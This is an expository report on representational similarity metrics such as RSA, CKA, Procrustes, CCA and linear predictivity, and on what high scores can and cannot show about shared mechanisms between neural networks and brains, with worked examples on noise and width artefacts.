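# What representational similarity metrics can establish about shared cognitive mechanisms

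## What is compared, and what "the same mechanism" would mean

Representational similarity metrics measure how similar the internal activity of two systems is when both receive the same inputs. Neuroscientists use them to compare artificial neural networks with brains, or one brain with another, and machine-learning researchers use them to compare networks with each other. Researchers often treat a high score as evidence that the two systems work in the same way. The strength of that evidence depends on how the score is produced and on what "work in the same way" means.

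*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) makes a typical comparison. The researchers showed 5,760 images to two macaque monkeys and fed the same images to a vision network. Each image had a rendered 3D object from one of eight categories, such as faces or cars, on an unrelated natural background, and the objects varied widely in position, size and pose. Electrodes recorded responses at 168 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the high-level visual area most often compared with vision networks. For each site, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the network's 1,250 output units to the responses to some of the images, then used the same weights to predict responses to held-out images. At the median site, the predictions accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance, which is the variation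 in response across images after correcting for trial-to-trial noise. The best rival model accounted for about half as much. Only the final weights were fitted to neural data. An automated search had selected the network itself for how well it recognised objects.

### From images to a matrix

A vision network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function such as a threshold. The first layer takes its inputs from the pixels, and each later layer takes its inputs from the one before. An image therefore produces one number per unit, and the list of numbers for a whole layer is that layer's activity pattern for the image.

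Neurons in the brain signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode in the cortex picks up the spikes of one or a few cells close to its tip. Yamins and colleagues showed each image for 100 milliseconds and averaged the spike count between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared, which again gives one number per site per image. The same neuron responds a little differently each time it is shown the same image, so experimenters repeat at least some of their images. *An extensive dataset of spiking activity* introduced macaque recordings that several current studies use. The animals saw 22,248 images once and another 100 images thirty times each, according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026). The electrodes sampled between 200 and 512 neurons in each of three visual areas.

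Most human data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs no surgery. A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen that occur a few seconds after neural activity. It measures them in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. A voxel's value therefore averages over many more cells, and changes more slowly, than an electrode's spike count, which comes from only a few. Researchers often use both kinds of data together. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, compared their networks with spikes from two macaques and with fMRI from eight people who each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes.

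Whatever the instrument, the activity patterns can be arranged in a matrix with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, electrode site or voxel, so n stimuli and d units give an n × d matrix. In the study by Yamins and colleagues, the matrix is 5,760 × 1,250 for the network's output layer and 5,760 × 168 for IT cortex. Each row is the pattern of activity for one stimulus, and "representation" in this literature usually means no more than such a pattern. The stimulus set is the collection of inputs that correspond to the rows.

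Each row stands for the same picture in both matrices, but the columns do not correspond, because no unit in the network is the counterpart of a particular electrode and the numbers of units and electrodes differ. One solution is to fit a mapping from one set of columns to the other and test it on new stimuli, as Yamins and colleagues did. The resulting score is called linear predictivity. The other solution is to drop the columns and keep only the distance between the activity patterns for each pair of stimuli. These distances make up the representational geometry, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates them between the two systems. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used RSA to compare 37 models with human IT, measured by fMRI, and monkey IT, measured by cell recording. RSA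 scales well because every system yields a square matrix of the same size, however many units it has. This allowed Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, to compare 162 vision models on 22,248 object images.

### Two coin sorters

In this report, a mechanism is a set of parts and their activities, organised so that together they produce some capacity. Philosophers have refined this definition in competing ways.

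Suppose two machines sort US coins. In one, each coin lands on a sprung pan, and how far the pan sinks determines which chute opens. In the other, coins roll along a slot that gradually widens, and each drops through where the gap first exceeds its diameter. Both put every dime, cent, nickel and quarter into the right bin. They have the same capacity but different mechanisms, because the first sorts by weight and the second by diameter, and the second has nothing that corresponds to the pan and spring.

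Suppose an investigator who cannot see inside the machines records one internal reading per coin from each, how far the pan sinks in one and how far the coin rolls in the other. For simplicity, assume the first reading is proportional to weight and the second rises linearly with diameter. A dime weighs 2.27 g and is 17.9 mm across; a cent, 2.50 g and 19.1 mm; a nickel, 5.00 g and 21.2 mm; a quarter, 5.67 g and 24.3 mm. If we rank the six pairs of coins by difference in weight and then by difference in diameter, the two rankings agree except that cent–nickel and nickel–quarter change places, so the rank correlation is 0.94. A linear fit from weight to diameter explains about 90% of the variance in diameter. Both numbers are correct, and the readings line up because the heavier coins among these four are also wider.

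We can tell the machines apart by sticking 2.5 g of putty to the face of a cent without widening it. The first machine then sends the cent to the nickel bin, while the second still sends it to the cent bin.

### Six claims

"These two systems are similar" can mean at least six things, and the coin sorters satisfy some of them.

| Claim | What has to hold | The two coin sorters |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The same inputs lead to the same outputs | Yes, for ordinary coins |
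| Same information available | What a simple readout can recover from one system's activity, it can recover from the other's | Yes, for the value of an ordinary coin |
| Same geometry | The same stimuli lie close together, and the same ones far apart | Nearly |
| Same input features used | The same properties of the input drive the activity and, through it, the output | No |
| Same causal organisation | The parts correspond, and changes to corresponding parts have corresponding effects | No |
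| Same kind of mechanism | Both belong to one type of mechanism, at a stated level of detail | Depends on the level |

The metrics test the claims about information and geometry. In *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter, Alex Williams explains that a high regression score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means the two organise that information similarly. Regression scores also depend on which system is used to predict the other. A network's activity may predict a brain area's activity well even when the reverse prediction is poor, whereas a correlation of distances is the same in both directions.

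The two claims are related, though. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that if noise is equally strong in all directions, the full set of distances captures what information any linear readout could obtain. In that case, representations with completely matching geometry also match in linearly available information, but the converse does not hold. If one axis of a representation is stretched tenfold, a regression will shrink the matching weight and predict just as well, but the distances between stimuli may change greatly.

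Neither score establishes the claim about input features, though this is easy to overlook. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) call a neural response *sensitive* to a feature if it carries information about that feature. They measure sensitivity as I(s; r) / H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature s and I(s; r) is how much knowing the response r reduces it. The ratio is 1 if the response fully determines the feature and 0 if it carries no information about it. They call a response *functional* if later processing uses it. A response can be sensitive without being functional. For example, activity may spill over into an area that plays no part in the task, and an experimenter could decode the feature from that area just as well.

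Their worked example is a search for a neural response to ripeness in apples, using a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe. A response to colour will then look like a response to ripeness. The solution is to use a variety that can be green when ripe, so that the two properties vary independently. Colour and ripeness are correlated in the first variety, as weight and diameter are in the coins, and no refinement of the score would help while the stimuli preserve that correlation.

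A claim in one row of the table does not necessarily imply the claims in the rows above it. Two copies of the weighing machine, one set for US coins and the other for euros, have the same causal organisation but sort the same coins differently. Swapping two bins under one of two identical machines changes its behaviour but not its internal geometry. Sameness of kind is looser still, because it depends on how the machines are described. The weighing and rolling machines are of the same kind if the description is "measure one physical property, compare it with fixed thresholds, open a gate", but of different kinds if the description names the property. Using evidence for one claim to support another therefore requires a further argument, which may need facts about the stimuli or the rest of the system.

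### How researchers read the scores

Some researchers who report a high similarity score plainly mean more than the score measures. For *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) recorded brain activity from 15 people viewing 118 photographs, using fMRI for location and magnetoencephalography, which senses the brain's magnetic fields, for timing. They correlated the geometry of this activity with that of an eight-layer network trained to recognise objects, and found that higher layers matched areas further along the visual pathways. They also made a claim about what shaped the brain's representations, writing that the results suggest hierarchies of visual representations emerge in the human brain "as the result of task constraints of object categorization posed in everyday life".

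Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, quote this passage as an example of inferring mechanism from matching geometry. They also cite Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who helped develop RSA. He concluded that deep networks for object recognition may differ from brains in their nonlinearities and learning algorithms, yet they learn "internal representations that are highly similar" to those in human and monkey IT cortex.

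The quotation is slightly unfair to Cichy and colleagues. It leaves out their opening words, "These results suggest that", and they had more evidence than one correlation. They also tested an untrained network, one trained on scenes, one trained with randomly assigned labels and one trained on noise. All of them correlated with brain activity to some degree, but only the networks trained on real object or scene categories had higher layers that matched later brain responses. This is decent evidence that training on categories gives a *network* its brain-like ordering. Concluding that the same pressure shaped the brain requires assuming that similar results have similar causes. Even with that assumption, Mehta and Bonner's findings make it harder to say which task shaped the brain. Networks that learned to tell apart as few as eight broad classes matched or exceeded the brain alignment of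 the same architecture trained on 1,000. But networks trained on classes derived from raw pixel statistics aligned with the brain less well than untrained networks did.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) is a recent example of a strong reading. It reports alignment scores between human brain activity and more than 600 language and vision models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and treats the scores as "compelling evidence" that training for performance drives AI systems toward "brain-like computational strategies". A strategy is a way of doing something, so this claim goes well beyond the geometry of representations.

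Other authors are more careful. Mehta and Bonner describe RSA as a test of whether two systems agree on which stimuli are relatively similar and which are distinct. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many authors use "similarity in representations" only as shorthand for similarity in representational geometries. But they add that the shorthand still encourages readers to assume that the two systems transform their inputs in similar ways, or that later stages decode the results in similar ways. Their own experiments examine whether either assumption is safe.

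### The level at which a mechanism could be shared

A network and a brain differ physically, but they could be alike in other ways. The usual framework for describing these comes from the vision scientist David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The first is the task, which covers what the system computes and why. The second is the algorithm, which covers the internal representations the system uses and the steps it takes from input to output. The third is the physical realisation of those steps in neurons, silicon or brass. The two coin sorters share a task but use different algorithms. A steel copy and a plastic copy of the weighing machine share both task and algorithm, and differ only in material.

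Researchers who train a network to recognise objects give it roughly one of the tasks of the primate visual system, so they build in some agreement about the task. The physical parts obviously differ, since cells fire spikes and units output numbers. The open question is whether the algorithms are similar. Williams also places the question at this level, suggesting that brains and artificial networks may compute in similar ways despite being built differently. Claiming a shared mechanism then means claiming that the stages of processing and the operations linking them correspond, regardless of what the two systems are made of.

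An n × d matrix records the states of one stage for n inputs, but not the operations that produced those states or the ones that use them next. Comparisons of this sort can still lead to a mechanism, and Williams gives an example from physiology in The Transmitter. In the 1960s, scientists found that the thickness of the kidney's inner region correlates closely, across species, with the ability to produce concentrated urine. This correlation was a key clue in confirming and refining the account of countercurrent multiplication, the mechanism by which kidneys concentrate urine. Williams writes that the thickness mattered only because it pointed toward that mechanism.

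## How the scores are calculated and what each ignores

We can compare three systems on four pictures: a red circle, a green circle, a red square and a green square. System A has two units. The first outputs 0 for red and 1 for green, and the second outputs 0 for circles and 1 for squares. If we plot one unit against the other, the pictures sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. System B has the same square rotated by 45 degrees, and system C has A's square with the colour axis stretched tenfold.

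| Picture | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Green circle | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (10, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| Green square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (10, 1) |

Which of two representations is more similar to a third depends on the score. Every score has invariances, which are changes to a representation that leave the score the same. Some common scores are invariant to rotation, some to stretching, and some to both.

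### Distances and inner products

For RSA, researchers collect each system's distances between stimuli in a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix, then correlate the two tables. Four pictures give six pairs, with these squared distances:

| Pairs that differ in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Shape only (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both (2 pairs) | 2 | 2 | 101 |

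The columns for A and B are identical, so their RSA score is 1. For A and C, we subtract each column's mean, which is 1.33 for A and 67.33 for C. That leaves −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67 for A, and 32.67, −66.33 and 33.67 for C. Over all six pairs, the products of these deviations sum to 67.3, and their squares sum to 1.33 for A and 13,201 for C. The Pearson correlation is therefore 67.3 / √(1.33 × 13,201) = 0.51.

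RSA can also use the Spearman correlation, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) does. This correlation replaces each distance with its rank. That raises the score for A and C to 0.87, because ranks show that colour now separates the pictures more than shape does, but not by how much.

Researchers also choose how to measure the distance between two patterns. A popular measure is 1 minus their correlation across units, which ignores each pattern's average level and overall strength. Two patterns that are almost pure noise can therefore be far apart even though nobody could use them to tell the stimuli apart.

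RSA with Euclidean distances is invariant to rotation, reflection and multiplying all units by the same number. RSA with correlation distance is not invariant to rotation, because rotating the axes changes the average across units. A perfect score with Euclidean distances does not determine which units carry which information, and a perfect rank-based score also does not determine the relative sizes of the distances.

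Linear CKA starts from inner products instead. First, we subtract each unit's mean over the stimuli, which gives centred matrices X and Y with one row per stimulus. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. After centring, each of A's units is ±0.5, so XᵀX has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and its norm is √2. For C, YᵀY has 100 and 1 on the diagonal, with norm √10,001, and XᵀY has 10 and 1, whose squares sum to 101. The score is 101 / (1.414 × 100.005) = 0.71. For A and B, the four entries of XᵀY are all 0.71 or −0.71. Their squares sum to 2, and both norms are √2, so CKA is 1.

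The last calculation explains why CKA ignores rotation. No unit in B correlates with a unit in A more strongly than 0.71, but CKA adds the squared correlations over all four pairs of units, and each pair contributes one half, for a total of 2. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA as a way to compare networks, shows that this sum equals a sum over pairs of stimuli, namely the inner product of the two systems' stimulus-by-stimulus similarity matrices. CKA therefore compares geometry and has the same invariances as Euclidean RSA. Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter that RSA and CKA become formally equivalent once RSA includes a mean-centring step. In our example, the scores of 0.51 and 0.71 differ only because the two methods subtract different things before comparing.

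The stretch greatly lowers both scores. If we delete A's shape unit, the remaining one-unit system scores 0.71 on CKA and 0.50 on RSA when compared with A. These scores are almost identical to C's, even though C carries full information about shape and the one-unit system carries none.

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud of points to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance: d = min ‖X − YQ‖, where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. The best Q comes directly from a singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which splits the matrix into two rotations and a set of stretches called singular values. The squared distance is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values. For A and B it is 0. For A and C it is 2 + 101 − 2 × 11 = 81, so d = 9.

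Much of that 9 comes from the difference in overall size. If we first scale both matrices to norm 1, the match is 11 / √(2 × 101) = 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Gröger and colleagues convert the distance to a score with 1 − d/‖Y‖, which gives 0.10 if C is Y but −5.4 if A is Y. But the raw distance is the same in both directions. Williams points out another advantage of such metrics, that two systems very close to a third cannot be far from each other.

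### Fitted linear maps

To score linear predictivity on the held-out stimuli, researchers compute

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

for each predicted unit, then report the mean or median. To predict C from A, we multiply colour by 10 and leave shape alone. To predict A from C, we divide colour by 10. R² is 1 both ways, and it stays at 1 on held-out stimuli, because any three corners determine the weights and intercept that place the fourth. B also predicts A perfectly, and A predicts B.

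The scores in the two directions can differ. A predicts the one-unit system's colour unit perfectly, but that unit explains only half of A's variance.

Without held-out data or a penalty on the weights, R² is unaffected by any invertible linear change to the predicting system, such as rotating, stretching or shearing it without losing information. Some of these changes to the predicted system do affect R². If researchers pool the variance over all units, as Kornblith and colleagues do, stretching one target unit makes it count for more. If they score each unit separately, as is common with brain recordings, a unit's scale doesn't affect its score.

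Regression usually includes a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, which weakens the invariance. Ridge regression, for example, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the error. With λ = 1, predicting A from C recovers 99% of the size of the colour signal (100/101) but only half that of the shape signal (1/2), because colour lies on the stretched axis and needs only a small weight. Even without a penalty, a perfect score does not show how the predicting system arranges its information, which units carry it, or what else the system represents.

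Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) fits weights on both sides. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with those already found. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the singular values of

Σ_X^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_Y^(−1/2),

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices within each system and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. Up to a common factor that cancels, Σ_XY for A and C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and Σ_Y^(−1/2) has 1/10 and 1. The product has 1 and 1, so both canonical correlations are 1. Researchers report the average of the ρ's or of their squares.

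CCA scores stay the same when either system's responses undergo an invertible linear transformation. A perfect score means that each system's responses are a linear transformation of the other's, but their scales and distances can differ. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score with this invariance cannot distinguish between systems that each have at least as many independent units as there are stimuli. With centred data, one unit fewer is enough, so any two systems with three independent units would get a perfect CCA score on our four pictures, whatever their units responded to. This is a practical problem because some layers of image networks have more units than their training set has images.

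Two variants of CCA are meant to reduce its sensitivity to low-variance directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only the principal components, the directions of greatest variance, that together explain a chosen share of the variance, and then applies CCA. A threshold of 99% removes shape from C, because colour accounts for 100/101 of C's variance. The one remaining canonical correlation is 1, so the score is still perfect even though the comparison no longer includes C's shape unit.

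Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every correlation but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original activity. The score for A and C is 1 because both of their correlations are 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that PWCCA is closely related to regression, whose R² is a similarly weighted average of the squared canonical correlations. In their formula, the weights depend on the individual units, so PWCCA is generally not even invariant to rotation.

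### Neighbours and single units

The mutual nearest-neighbour score discards most of the geometry. For each stimulus i, it takes the set N(i) of its k nearest neighbours in each system and averages the overlap:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

With k = 2, the red circle's neighbours in A are the green circle and the red square. In C, the red square is at distance 1, the green circle at 10 and the green square at 10.05, so its two nearest neighbours are the same as in A. The same is true of the other pictures, so mKNN is 1. With so few pictures, though, two random lists of neighbours would share two-thirds of their members on average.

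The score is invariant to any change that preserves the neighbour sets. If the stimuli form tight clusters with more than k members each, one could rearrange the clusters freely, as long as they stayed apart, without changing it. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, add the distances back in. They give each shared neighbour the weight

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

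where D is the distance divided by the 90th percentile of distances in that system, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. With τ = 1, the score for A and C falls from 1 to 0.43.

One-to-one matching pairs each unit of one system with a unit of the other so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. Unlike all the methods so far, it cannot give a perfect score to systems whose individual units respond to different things. For A and C, the colour units and the shape units pair up perfectly and the score is 1. For A and B, every pair correlates at 0.71 or −0.71, so the best average is 0.71. The score does not depend on the order of the units or, because it uses correlations, on the scale of each one.

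Strict pairing requires equal numbers of units. *Soft Matching Distance* extends it to systems of different sizes by letting a unit divide its weight among several partners. Suppose another system has two copies of A's colour unit and one copy of A's shape unit. Each of A's two units carries weight 1/2, and each of the other system's three units carries 1/3. A's shape unit can place only 1/3 on its copy, and the remaining 1/6 must go to a colour unit, with which it has zero correlation. The highest possible score, using correlations, is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. The score therefore depends on how many units have each kind of response.

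*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) also lists pairwise matching, which finds the best partner for each unit separately, so several units can share one. This method would score this case at 1, and its score can change depending on which system's units are matched to the other's. Even a perfect one-to-one match does not show how each unit's responses arise or how later stages use them.

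### Invariance as a hypothesis

The scores disagree about the example even though it has no noise and every value is known exactly.

| Score | A and B | A and C | Changes that do not affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (squared distances, Pearson) | 1 | 0.51 | Rotation; one rescaling of all units |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 | Rotation; one rescaling of all units |
| Procrustes (after scaling to norm 1) | 1 | 0.77 | Rotation; one rescaling of all units |
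| Linear predictivity (no penalty) | 1 | 1 | Any invertible linear change in the predictor |
| CCA | 1 | 1 | Any invertible linear change in either system |
| mKNN (k = 2) | 1 | 1 | Anything that preserves neighbour sets |
| One-to-one matching | 0.71 | 1 | Reordering units; rescaling each unit |

B is more similar to A than C is under RSA, CKA and Procrustes, C is more similar under one-to-one matching, and B and C tie on the other three scores. Choosing a score means deciding which differences between two systems matter, which is a hypothesis about how the systems work.

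The argument for ignoring a stretch is that the next stage can undo it by shrinking the matching weight. Kornblith and colleagues note more generally that if a network layer's activity changes from X to XM, where M is any invertible matrix, changing the next layer's weights from W to M⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged.

They nevertheless argue against this invariance, because scale affects learning. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting points also tend to agree on their largest principal components, so they have scale in common. Scale also matters when units are noisy. If every unit has the same amount of noise, colour is much easier to read than shape in C, whereas the two are equally easy to read in A.

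A rotation is also invertible, so the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues defend this invariance by arguing that networks usually start from random weights with no preferred direction, so a rotated starting point is just as likely. But their argument holds exactly only in certain cases, such as linear networks, and most networks apply a threshold to each unit separately. If the threshold sets negative values to 0, B's red square moves from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), while nothing in A changes.

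Rotation also changes single-unit tuning, which is how a neuron's response depends on the properties of the stimulus. A's first unit responds to colour and its second to shape. B's first unit gives the same response to a red circle and a green square, and its second gives the same response to a green circle and a red square. Without its first unit, A can no longer distinguish red from green, whereas B confuses only the green circle and the red square. CKA and Euclidean RSA score these two systems as identical, so they cannot support a claim that cells in a brain area correspond to units in a model.

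Data can sometimes help decide which differences a metric should ignore. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) notes that researchers have reached little consensus on the correct method, and bases its own comparison on the transformations needed to map one animal's responses onto another's. A metric that ignores more than those differences is too lenient for testing a model of that brain area, while one that ignores less would reject another member of the same species. Another approach is to learn the invariances. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023; journal version 2025), a survey by Klabunde and colleagues, a measure called ContraSim trains an encoder before comparing representations, and the encoder's training examples determine what the measure ignores. Choosing those examples therefore means adopting a hypothesis about which differences don't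 matter.

### Noise in the distances and at the top of the scale

Noise in brain recordings makes distances look larger than they are. Suppose an experimenter measures system A with noise of variance 1 on each unit for the red circle and no noise for the other pictures. The squared distances from the red circle to the other three pictures each grow by 2 on average. The expected squared distance between the red circle and the green circle rises from 1 to 3, while the one between the green circle and the red square stays at 2, so their order is reversed. The expected squared distances correlate at only 0.43 with the true ones. If the noise were equal for every picture, all the expected squared distances would grow by the same amount and the correlation would still be 1.

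Cross-validated distances remove this bias. They require at least two independent measurements of each pattern, for example from separate scanning runs. If x and x′ are the patterns from the two runs, the squared distance between stimuli i and j is

(xᵢ − xⱼ) · (x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ).

The noise in the first factor is unrelated to the noise in the second, so it cancels on average. An estimate can be negative when the true distance is near zero, and researchers keep the negative values because dropping them would bring back the bias. Cross-validation for these distances splits repeated measurements of the same stimuli, whereas for linear predictivity it splits the stimuli. An image that an animal saw only once can therefore contribute to predictivity but not to a cross-validated distance.

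*Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends a version called crossnobis, which also scales down directions in which the recordings are noisy. It seems to be the most reliable estimate for fMRI-like data.

Noise also lowers the best score a model can reach. If a neuron's responses have variance S across stimuli, and each presentation adds noise with variance N, then a perfect model scores R² = S / (S + N/m) against responses averaged over m presentations. With S = N, this noise ceiling is 0.50 for one presentation and 0.97 for thirty. Researchers estimate the ceiling from how well repeated measurements agree, then divide the raw score by it. The median of 48.5% that Yamins and colleagues reported is on this corrected scale. At a site with a ceiling of 0.50, that score would correspond to a raw R² of about 0.24.

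*Statistical inference on representational geometries* estimates the ceiling for RSA from differences between subjects. The upper bound is the average score of the distance matrix that best fits all the subjects. With Pearson correlation, that matrix is the average of the subjects' standardised matrices. This bound is too high because each subject's own noise is part of the average. The lower bound comes from testing each subject against the average of the other subjects' matrices, and it is too low because that average is itself noisy.

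The existing data give no grounds for rejecting a model that reaches the ceiling, but more data could raise the ceiling and reveal an error in the model. A model can also reach the ceiling despite differences from the brain that the score ignores. For example, if A were the brain and C the model, C would reach the ceiling on linear predictivity.

### Different scores, different rankings

The same disagreement appears with real models and brains. Ansh Soni and colleagues reported this in a 2024 preprint, *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites this preprint and work by Ahlert and colleagues as evidence that different measures rank the same models inconsistently.

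*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, with two sets of neural recordings from monkeys. The choice of measure changed which networks were rated most like the data, and even whether the networks beat two baselines made by modifying the neural data itself. The value that counted as good also varied with the measure and the dataset.

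The disagreement therefore goes beyond the order of closely matched models. Because of it, a raw score such as 0.7 has no fixed meaning, especially as the scales differ. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes measures that run from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1, and from 1 down without limit. xcorr's neuroscience blog post *How can a neural network be like the brain?* (2023) jokingly summarizes the usual practice as treating big numbers as good and small numbers as bad.

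Similarity measures can be tested on cases where the right answer is known. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of the same design from different random starting points and checked whether each measure matched a layer in one network to the same layer in another. CKA identified the matching layers where the CCA-based measures failed. This is good evidence that CKA detects something stable about trained layers, but it does not settle which score to use for brains, because no one knows in advance which parts should match.

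*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures by how well they tracked differences in behaviour. Procrustes and linear CKA did best, and linear predictivity did only moderately well. Gröger and colleagues cite *ReSi* (2024), a general benchmark for similarity measures, and the survey among the work showing that metrics with different invariances can lead to qualitatively different conclusions.

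Small choices within one method can affect how well it works. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* used recordings from six visual areas of the mouse brain to test how reliably RSA could identify which area a sample came from. The Pearson correlation between distance matrices worked better for some areas, while cosine similarity, which differs only in not subtracting the mean distance first, worked better for others.

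Williams and *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* both recommend reporting several metrics. This helps most when the metrics have different invariances, since those with similar ones, such as RSA and CKA, give largely the same information. The evidence for a model is stronger if it leads on both one-to-one matching and CKA than if it leads on only one. When the scores differ, the pattern can indicate how the representations differ. In our example, a CKA of 1 with a matching score of 0.71 points to a rotation, and perfect predictivity in both directions with a CKA of 0.71 points to a stretch.

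## Scores that rise without any shared structure

The scores in the last section came from four pictures and one or two units. Real layers can have thousands of units, often more than there are stimuli. At that size, some metrics produce high scores even for two matrices of random numbers.

### Wide representations

Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, in n rows and d_x and d_y columns. No unit in X has any true correlation with a unit in Y, but over n stimuli their sample covariance will rarely be exactly 0. It averages n products that each have mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is about 1/n, or exactly 1/(n − 1) after centring. CKA adds these squares over every pair of units. The expected total, as Gröger and colleagues prove, is therefore

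d_x · d_y / (n − 1).

The cross-covariance energy is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit on one side and every unit on the other. With 1,024 stimuli and 1,024 units on each side, a typical chance covariance is only about 0.03, but there are more than a million of them, and their squares add up to about 1,025.

The denominator of CKA contains similar sums within each system. If both systems have d units, the d variances of about 1 contribute d to each sum, and the chance covariances between different units contribute about d²/n. This gives

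CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d).

The mutual nearest-neighbour score (mKNN) has a much lower chance level. If the representations are independent, each of the other n − 1 stimuli is equally likely to be one of a given stimulus's k nearest neighbours in Y. A neighbour in X is therefore also a neighbour in Y with probability k/(n − 1), however many units there are.

| Units in each system (n = 1,024) | Linear CKA by chance | mKNN by chance (k = 10) |
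|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 (d = n) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 (d = 8n) | 0.89 | 0.01 |

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives the chance level of CKA as 1 / √((1 + n/d_x)(1 + n/d_y)), where n is the number of inputs and d_x and d_y are the widths of the two systems. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula gives a chance CKA of 0.07 for the narrowest of these matrices and 0.71 for the widest.

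Real activity has a lower chance level than these random matrices, because a few directions carry most of the variance. The participation ratio measures the effective number of dimensions:

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. System A from the last section has two equal variances, so γ = 2. In system C they are in the ratio 100 to 1, so γ = 1.02. If we repeat the calculation above with unequal variances, γ takes the place of d and the chance level becomes about γ/(n + γ). A layer with 4,096 units but only 50 effective dimensions would score about 0.05 by chance over 1,024 images, compared with 0.80 if all its units were independent.

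Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, note that the effective dimension of neural networks is usually far below the number of units. That makes the artefact smaller but does not remove it. When Gröger and colleagues compared trained vision networks that differed only in width, the CKA the networks could reach by chance rose with their combined width (correlation 0.88).

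Width also inflates the scores of systems that share some structure. Suppose half the variance of each unit comes from a signal that both systems share and the rest is independent noise. Linear CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited stimuli, but with a fixed number of stimuli it approaches 1 as the number of units grows. In a very wide random representation, all the stimuli are about equally far apart, so any two such representations have nearly the same geometry.

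In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA stayed near 0 for unrelated data, while Procrustes similarity, like CKA, rose with width. Average CCA peaked when the number of units was close to the number of stimuli, and PWCCA approached its maximum beyond that point. Both patterns reflect the problem that Kornblith and colleagues identified with CCA when units outnumber stimuli.

### The best of many layer pairs

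Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304. Even if all the scores are noise, the highest of 2,304 will usually be above the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. For M layer pairs,

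expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes how far individual scores tend to rise above it, and C is a constant that can be set to 3. The proof adds up the probabilities that each pair exceeds a given level. It does not require the pairs to be independent, which matters because neighbouring layers have similar activity.

This is an upper limit on the inflation, which may be much smaller. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected maximum is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean with 144 pairs and 3.5 with 2,304. The standard deviation of CKA is tiny for large random matrices like those in the table, so width matters far more than depth. But deeper networks are often wider, and searching all the layers tends to select those with the highest chance level.

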